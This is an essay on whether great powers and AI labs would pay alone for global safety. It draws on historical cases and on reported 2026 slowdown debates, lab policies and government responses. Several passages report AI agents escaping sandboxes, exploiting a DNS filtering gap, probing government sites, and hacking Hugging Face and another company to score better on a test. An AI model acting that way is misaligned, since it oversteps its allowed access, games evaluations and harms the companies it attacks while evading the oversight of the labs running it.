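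Other countries are starting to do more. The European Space Agency launched Hera in October 2024 to examine what DART did to Dimorphos. It is also working with Japan on Ramses, a mission to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. China plans its own deflection test. In 2025 the White House proposed canceling an American mission to Apophis. If Europe and Japan still go, the United States will learn much of what it wanted to know without paying for it.

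### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated, in 1985 dollars, what Americans would gain if the United States cut CFCs alone and if other countries joined it under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) used these estimates, and Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) took them from Barrett's book.

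| | United States acts alone | Countries carry out the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 (15.7% with no action) | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 (50% with no action) | 49% | 1.2% |

The United States passed Olson's test because its estimated benefit was about 65 times the cost. Almost all of that benefit was better health, since the EPA expected CFCs to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. The EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, as Sunstein concedes, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The council's study helped settle a dispute between the EPA and a skeptical budget office.

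The last row of the table shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. American cuts alone would have slowed the damage for some decades, but other countries' growing emissions would have destroyed nearly as much ozone by 2100 as with no American cuts. Other countries' help would have brought Americans another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost to the United States. An American AI pause has the same weakness as cutting emissions alone, except that a rival's AI could undo it within months.

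Many of those countries had less reason to act. European governments wanted to freeze emissions, while the United States proposed cutting them by 95%. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the treaty's limits and a fund that began with $400 million. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't comply. Barrett gives more weight than Sunstein to enforcement and to the danger that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

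American companies wanted a treaty too. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was developing substitutes and would sell more of them if its foreign competitors also had to give up CFCs.

The United States acted first, but it made only some of the cuts alone. In 1978, when it accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, it banned CFCs in most spray cans, and American aerosol production fell by almost 95%. It then made no further cuts on its own, and in 1982 members of an American delegation said they wouldn't have supported the ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. When the United States pushed for international controls in 1983, it first asked other countries to copy the ban it already had. So nobody knows whether it would have made the full cuts without a treaty, though the estimates imply it should have.

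The American ban on CFC aerosols helped foreign competitors, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. The United States lost little, because CFCs were not especially profitable and people could easily live without spray cans. Americans had already cut their aerosol purchases by more than half before the ban. By the EPA's figures, the United States could have lost another $1.35 trillion to its rivals, about 30% of its 1985 GDP, before acting alone stopped being worthwhile.

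### Smallpox

Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. The United States had been free of the disease since 1949. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history of eradication, puts the American cost of keeping smallpox out at $150 million for 1968, mainly for vaccinations and the working time people lost to them. The vaccine also killed nine Americans that year.

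Eradicating the disease worldwide was cheap by comparison. Between 1967 and 1979, international donors spent $98 million and the affected countries about $200 million. If the United States had paid the whole cost, it would have recovered the money in about two years. It paid only part, and every 26 days it now saves as much as it contributed.

A group with one member that gains enough to pay alone should have had no trouble raising the money to eradicate smallpox. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) finds that financing was difficult even though the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the cost. In 1966 the World Health Organization's members approved the first $2.4 million by a very narrow margin. The United States had at first opposed the eradication effort. Donald Henderson, who led the global program, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the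 country got involved indirectly, through a measles vaccine trial in what is now Burkina Faso.

The smallpox eradication program nearly ran out of money just before it succeeded. In July 1975 it expected a shortfall of about $1.2 million for the next year, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. In 1968 the United States had spent that much every three days protecting itself from smallpox. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, Henderson wrote that there was no money to continue there beyond April or May.

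One likely reason is that the United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972. It already had much of the savings it could expect from eradication, so it had less to gain from finishing the work than it had from starting it. A government could similarly relax its AI safety efforts after solving the problems that cost it the most in the short term.

The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox eradication campaign in 1958 and contributed mostly vaccine. Of the 465 million doses that countries donated through the World Health Organization, 298 million were Soviet and only 2.4 million were American, according to *Vaccination in the Intensified Programme*. The Soviet Union also gave additional doses directly to countries in Asia and Africa. The United States provided nearly all the international aid for the campaign in western and central Africa. Both superpowers contributed at the height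 of the Cold War, although each could have left the work to the other.

Rich donors could not have eradicated smallpox by themselves, because eradication is a weakest-link good. After Bangladesh's war of independence, returning refugees brought smallpox back to a country that had eliminated it. Donors could buy vaccine, but the affected countries still had to employ tens of thousands of people to search villages, isolate the sick and vaccinate their neighbors. The World Health Organization (WHO) couldn't force governments to take part, and some concealed cases. The WHO sent independent experts to 63 countries to check that the disease was gone, because no country would safely stop vaccinating until it trusted that the others were free of smallpox.

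Unlike vaccination, keeping the smallpox virus gave a country an advantage over its rivals. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who later defected, described preparations to produce smallpox in large quantities during the 1980s. Eradication had made the virus a better weapon, because countries had stopped vaccinating. The Soviet Union had been generous with vaccine but was unwilling to give up a possible military advantage.

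### Paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, with long-range missiles in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Guards were going unpaid, and American officials feared that someone would steal or sell a warhead. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed using $400 million of the US defense budget to secure and destroy the weapons. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8, although a broader aid proposal for $1 billion had failed shortly before.

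Over the next two decades the Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on the Nunn-Lugar program. The program helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and some 30 missile submarines. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. The money also paid for fences, alarms and safer railcars in Russia, and for dismantling a huge anthrax factory in Kazakhstan.

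Suppose that a stolen weapon would have killed 100,000 Americans. At $10 million per life, the loss would have been $1 trillion, so the program would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of such an attack by 0.8 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible given the chaos of the early 1990s, though nobody can observe the thefts the program prevented. The program also wasn't solely responsible for eliminating the missiles, because arms control treaties already required Russia to destroy many of them.

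Critics complained that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons. This is a reasonable worry whenever a country pays for a rival's safety, and it would apply to subsidies for safety work at Chinese AI labs. In this case the United States still gained overall, because the missiles it helped to destroy could have hit American cities and it kept thousands of its own.

Ukraine gave up more, because the nuclear weapons on its soil might eventually have given it a deterrent, even though Moscow controlled the launch codes. It surrendered them in return for compensation and security assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia signed in 1994. Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. A country asked to give up advanced AI in return for assurances is likely to remember this.

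The United States paid for most of the early work, and in 2002 its allies promised to raise up to $10 billion over ten years for similar work, matching $10 billion from the United States. The work in Russia depended on Russian consent, however many countries paid. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security in 2014.

### When nobody stabilized the world economy

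In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and so long because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States would not. To stabilize it, a country had to keep buying other countries' goods during the slump, keep lending abroad and rescue foreign banks in a panic. Britain had done much of this before the First World War, but by 1929 only the United States was rich enough to do it.

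The United States largely stopped lending abroad, and in 1930 Congress raised tariffs on thousands of imports, although more than 1,000 economists had asked President Hoover to veto the bill. Other countries retaliated. By 1933 the value of world trade had fallen by about two-thirds.

In May 1931 Austria's largest bank, the Credit-Anstalt, announced enormous losses. A group of central banks lent Austria about $14 million, which ran out within days, and France attached political conditions to further help. The panic spread to Germany and then to Britain. A loan ten times as large would have equaled about 0.2% of American GDP in 1931. The following year, the American economy shrank by about 13%. If such a loan had prevented even a fiftieth of that fall, the United States would have come out ahead even if it had paid for the whole loan alone.

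Nobody can be sure that it would have done so. The economist Barry Eichengreen argues that the gold standard spread the Depression by preventing governments from expanding their money supplies, and that it had been stable before 1914 because central banks cooperated, without a single leader. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blame the American slump mostly on the Federal Reserve's policy. If they are right, the United States could have done more good by fixing its policy at home than by rescuing Austria.

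Still, the case shows how a country can have an enormous stake and fail to act on it. Few American politicians thought their voters' jobs depended on an Austrian bank, while tariffs had obvious beneficiaries in almost every congressional district. In the expanded test, w was low, and so was the effect politicians thought they could have.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Payer's own gain | Cost | Could one country supply it? | Prize for not paying | Did it pay alone? |
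|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About $2.4 billion over a century, before discounting | $1.6 billion for NEO Surveyor | Yes | Almost none | Nearly, for detection |
| Ozone | $1.37 trillion from acting alone | $21 billion | Only for some decades | A larger share of the CFC market | In part, from 1978 until the treaty |
| Smallpox | About $150 million a year for the United States | $98 million from all donors, $200 million from affected countries | No | None for vaccination, but a weapon for keeping the virus | No |
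| Nunn-Lugar | Up to $1 trillion for each attack prevented | Roughly $8 billion | Yes, if Russia agreed | None | Mostly, until allies joined |
| World economy in the 1930s | A shorter or milder Depression | Loans and open markets | Disputed | Protection for home industries | Nobody paid |

Asteroid detection comes closest to Olson's privileged group, although the United States has the weakest financial case for it. The United States stood to gain far more than it spent on protecting the ozone layer and eradicating smallpox, but it needed other countries to do both. The size of a country's gain is therefore a better predictor of whether it will begin such an effort than of whether it can complete it alone.

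### The cases that people forget

Four of these five cases are successes, which makes great powers look more reliable than they are. Suppose that in 40 cases a great power would have gained by preventing a global danger alone, and that in ten of them it did. If historians wrote about eight of the ten successes but only three of the 30 failures, a reader would see a success rate of 73% when the true rate was 25%.

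Failures are especially easy to overlook when the disaster hasn't happened yet. Few people noticed that NASA missed its 2020 deadline for finding asteroids, because no large one hit. The Depression, by contrast, is famous because its damage was obvious.

Campaigns against two other diseases, malaria and yaws, failed. The United States was the largest funder of the global malaria campaign, which ran from 1955 to 1969. After it failed, some aid agencies refused to fund any more eradication programs. Health workers came close to eliminating yaws, a disfiguring skin disease that a single dose of penicillin cures, but governments lost interest as cases became rare, and the disease returned. The smallpox campaign could also have failed. *Lessons and Benefits* credits several of its national successes partly to lucky political developments.

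A fairer test would list the dangers that experts had identified in advance and count how many a great power paid to prevent. A list made before 2020 would have included pandemics, and every country had prepared for them far less than its own losses from Covid would have justified.

### What restraint would have cost

In all four cases where somebody paid, the payer gave up little or nothing to a rival. R in the expanded version of Olson's test was close to zero, so a government only had to weigh the benefit against a modest sum of money. These cases are therefore reasonable evidence that a great power might fund AI safety research or help a rival adopt the results. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would slow down its own AI program.

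The history of biological weapons helps show whether a great power would restrain itself alone. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons, whatever other countries did. This was real restraint, but American officials saw little military use for the weapons, and the country still had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

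The United States made a different choice about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon it expected to matter. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build it. Most of them hoped American restraint might set an example, and they thought existing atomic bombs would be enough to deter the Soviet Union if it went ahead. President Truman was more worried about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to continue.

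## What governments and labs have paid for on their own

If the leaders of a country or company feared an AI catastrophe as much as the arithmetic suggests they should, they would probably be spending heavily to prevent one. Their spending so far is therefore evidence of how much they think they have at stake. The evidence is imperfect, because they might also spend little if they doubted that spending more would help or hoped that someone else would pay.

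### Public money

The US government's AI testing center, now called CAISI, started with little money. In 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. NASA's asteroid search had about four times as much in 2025. If each American life is valued at $10 million, the institute's funding would be worth it to Americans if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 340 million. Even an official who accepted Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% for the total risk should have supported another $10 million if it would remove 1/34,000 of that risk.

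Britain pays more than the United States, though it has no frontier lab and a fifth as many people. Its AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 (roughly $85 million), about 40 times as much per person as Congress gave the American institute. This is the reverse of Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, in which the larger country pays more than its share. The size of each country's stake can't explain the difference, so it probably comes from how seriously each government takes the danger.

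The comparison is rough because other American agencies, including the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, also fund work on reliable AI, and CAISI's budget may have grown since 2024. But even if that budget had grown tenfold, the United States would still be spending about a quarter as much per person as Britain.

China's counterpart, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes, and the government publishes no comparable budget for it. The Chinese state also pays for safety research through ordinary university and laboratory funding, so the lack of a figure doesn't mean it spends little.

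No known government program comes anywhere near $100 billion. At its 2025 rate, Britain would need more than 1,100 years to spend that much.

### What the labs disclose

Companies publish far more about what they spend on data centers than about what they spend on safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, or more than $775 billion. Companies usually describe their safety spending only in general terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicizing AI risks, but he does not give the fraction.

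OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with its work said the team had never received anything close to that share.

Gan assumes that racing labs spend 5% of their compute on safety, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario rather than company accounts. In Gan's model, raising the share to 25% at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 54%. If the labs also kept to a common speed, the chance would fall to about 4%. So a lab that published a large safety budget could still be contributing to a very dangerous race.

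After its models broke out of test environments this summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the transfer costs $150 million, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Counting only the company's market value, the transfer would be worth that much if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 12,000. It would probably also make Anthropic's products more reliable, so it is weak evidence of how much the company's leaders fear extinction.

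### The July statement

The 2026 debate about slowing AI development began inside the industry. In June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score better on a test.

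A week later, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

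The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but they didn't yet ask any lab to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts saw a need for neutral, government-backed checks, because a lab that slowed alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals and couldn't prove it had slowed.

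Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, so survival required coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that the most common theme in the negative responses was "You could just stop."

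### Amodei's three steps

On September 12 Amodei went beyond the July statement and called for a slowdown now, giving two reasons in his essay. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

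Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In the expanded version of Olson's test, he is arguing mainly that e, the share of the risk that a delay could remove, has risen.

His plan has three steps:

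1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can raise legal problems.
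3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. It will give up some secrecy and staff time to the evaluators, but they won't make it fall behind. The limits on speed, which would make it give up part of the prize for winning the race, depend on other labs.

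Even so, the evaluators may be worth more than their cost suggests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it hard for two firms to hold back together. A lab that lets outsiders see its unreleased models gives its rivals less reason to suspect it, but this does little to make them hold back unless they open their own models to outsiders too.

Its rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He was talking about ways to give the public confidence in AI safety, such as independent auditors, and did not promise that OpenAI would slow down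 alone.

### Washington's answer

President Trump refused the next day. He said he didn't want to lose the American lead over China, and argued that winning would help deal with the risks, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details. A day later he called the warnings "a hoax".

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, told the labs to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same argument on television on September 20. He said a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026).

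Kratsios leaves the decision to slow down to the labs, which have much less to lose than the government does, though he is right that no law requires them to keep training more powerful models. By the standard measure, the United States has nearly 2,000 times as much at stake in an extinction as Anthropic does. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone makes everyone much safer but ends up worse off itself, so a government that wanted that safety would have to order the slowdown or pay for it.

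The administration has also shown that it can block a lab's models. In June it used export control law to block Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks, because officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. It then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders restricted finished models but did not limit the training of new ones, and they addressed hacking, a danger officials could already see.

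For most models, the government has relied on voluntary review. An executive order in June let companies decide whether to submit new models. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that by August the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. In September Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control, a defensive measure that does not set the United States back in the AI race.

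### Beijing's answer

China's government rejected Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. It described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, added that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

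Chinese leaders may still take the danger seriously. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI alone with the position of Xi Jinping, who urged safeguards when the two met. But China has not announced any limit on its own labs, and later talks, including those in Shenzhen, have not produced a limit either. China also has a reason to distrust the proposal, since a slowdown that preserved the American lead, combined with chip controls, would keep China in second place.

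### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Controls inside each company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
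- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026). Mascellino notes that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

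The accord doesn't limit how fast a lab may develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. It could still lower the risk if the auditors find real faults. Each signatory gives up little, since its main American rivals have promised the same thing.

The accord could also make a later slowdown easier. Auditors who already know a lab's systems could check whether it was keeping to a limit on how fast it develops AI, if the lab let them see its training runs. They couldn't check Chinese labs, none of which signed.

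### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has publicly interrupted its development twice since July. On August 18 it announced that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards.

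The second pause followed another escape, on September 20. OpenAI had given an agent a research task without open internet access. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, and abandoned the affected training run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. On September 28 OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over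 security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

Gan's model gives a rough upper limit on what the two training pauses cost. A month's delay costs a racing lab 2.75% of its expected value, so 25 days would cost about 2.3%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is $28 billion. If the only benefit to OpenAI were a lower chance of losing the whole company in a catastrophe, the pauses would have to cut that chance by about 2.3 percentage points to be worth the cost.

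The actual cost was probably much lower. The August pause stopped only part of the training, and during the September pause, ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other businesses kept running. Researchers could still plan experiments and write code, and the idle chips could serve customers. Fixing the leaks also protected OpenAI from lawsuits and from government orders like the ones in June.

These pauses are still good evidence that a lab will stop alone when its own systems have just failed. But they ended once OpenAI had added safeguards, and nobody expected them to last until alignment science caught up. The kind of slowdown Amodei wants would last a year or two, roughly 15 to 30 times as long as both pauses combined.

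### What the labs' policies promise

Anthropic once promised to pause training even if its rivals did not. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Version 2, published in October 2024, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

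Version 3 of the policy dropped the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The new policy still allows a delay if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which mainly the leader gains from slowing down alone.

Other labs have also made some of their safety commitments conditional. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face attack may have crossed that threshold. But OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, whether the lab adopts some protections depends on whether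 the rest of the field does.

Meta's 2025 policy looked stricter because the company promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so Meta's model wouldn't count if a rival had already released one that could do the same harm.

The reason for such exceptions is defensible, since one lab's caution removes less of a danger that a rival has already created. But if every lab has such an exception, the least careful one can loosen everyone's standards.

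### Were the calls self-serving?

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that protect established companies from new competitors. He added that the labs faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance said companies begging for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

Some facts support their suspicion. When Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A pause in training would free chips to serve customers, and if rivals paused too, OpenAI wouldn't fall behind. Amodei argues in his own essay that coordinated pacing would let labs take time for safety work without losing their commercial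 advantage.

Other facts are harder to explain this way. AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale, citing safety, though the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Many of the 1,386 employees who signed the July statement presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

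A selfish motive wouldn't make the danger less real. In Gan's model, a common rule more than triples each lab's expected payoff compared with racing, mostly because the lab is far more likely to survive. A company that cared only about profit and believed the risk was 75% would ask for such a rule but refuse to slow down alone.

The charge matters more for anyone inferring the labs' fears from their behavior. If a pause also saves computing power, avoids lawsuits and reassures customers, a lab might choose it without any fear of extinction. Sacks' point about liability explains OpenAI's short pauses well, but it explains the call to slow the whole industry less well, since a lab could reduce its liability by fixing its own systems.

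### Small stakes, futile restraint or waiting

Governments and labs have paid little so far, perhaps because they feel they have little at stake, because they think restraint by one of them would be useless, or because each is waiting for another to pay. Each explanation predicts different behavior.

| Explanation | Spending on safety research | Restraint alone | Response when a rival slows down |
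|---|---|---|---|
| The stake feels small | Low | None | Carries on |
| Restraint by one actor seems useless | Can still be high | Little | Becomes more willing to slow down |
| Each waits for another | Low while someone else might pay | Little while someone else might pay | Becomes less willing to slow down |

The best explanation for how little the American government has done is that its leaders see little at stake. Trump and his advisers openly dispute the danger, and Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic". A belief that China would race anyway can explain why Washington won't order a pause, but not why it spends so little on research, which could help whatever China does. Waiting for another country to pay is also a poor explanation, because no other country is about to fund a program on the scale the United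 States could afford.

The same government blocked models that it thought could help hackers, so it does see some stake in preventing harm from AI. It seems to respond to dangers that have already caused incidents and to give little weight to extinction, as research on disaster politics would predict. We can't tell from its behavior whether officials think the risk is very low or expect no political reward for reducing it.

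China's behavior is harder to interpret. Its leaders speak of keeping AI under human control but have not slowed their labs. Those labs are months behind the American ones, so a Chinese pause would do little to delay the most powerful AI, and even a frightened government might see no point in one. Outsiders don't have figures for the government's research spending, so they can't tell whether it is frightened.

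The labs fit the second explanation better than the others. Amodei puts the risk at 10 to 25%, so the stake he perceives is not small. Anthropic accepted evaluators on its own but left limits on speed to coordination, as a lab would if it thought only joint restraint would work. "Useless" is probably too strong, though, because a lab might believe that slowing down alone would lower the risk somewhat and still refuse because it would give up too much of the prize.

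There is some evidence that the labs and Washington were each waiting for the other to act. The labs asked Washington to build the tools for a slowdown, and Washington told the labs to slow themselves down. But in a volunteer's dilemma, an actor acts once it is sure that nobody else will. Trump's refusal in September should have convinced any lab that was only waiting for the government that the government would not act, yet no lab has since announced a long slowdown of its own.

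The labs also say that a rival's restraint would make their own easier, not that it would let everyone else relax. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test this, because a competitor that carried on for 11 days might still have followed a year-long pause.
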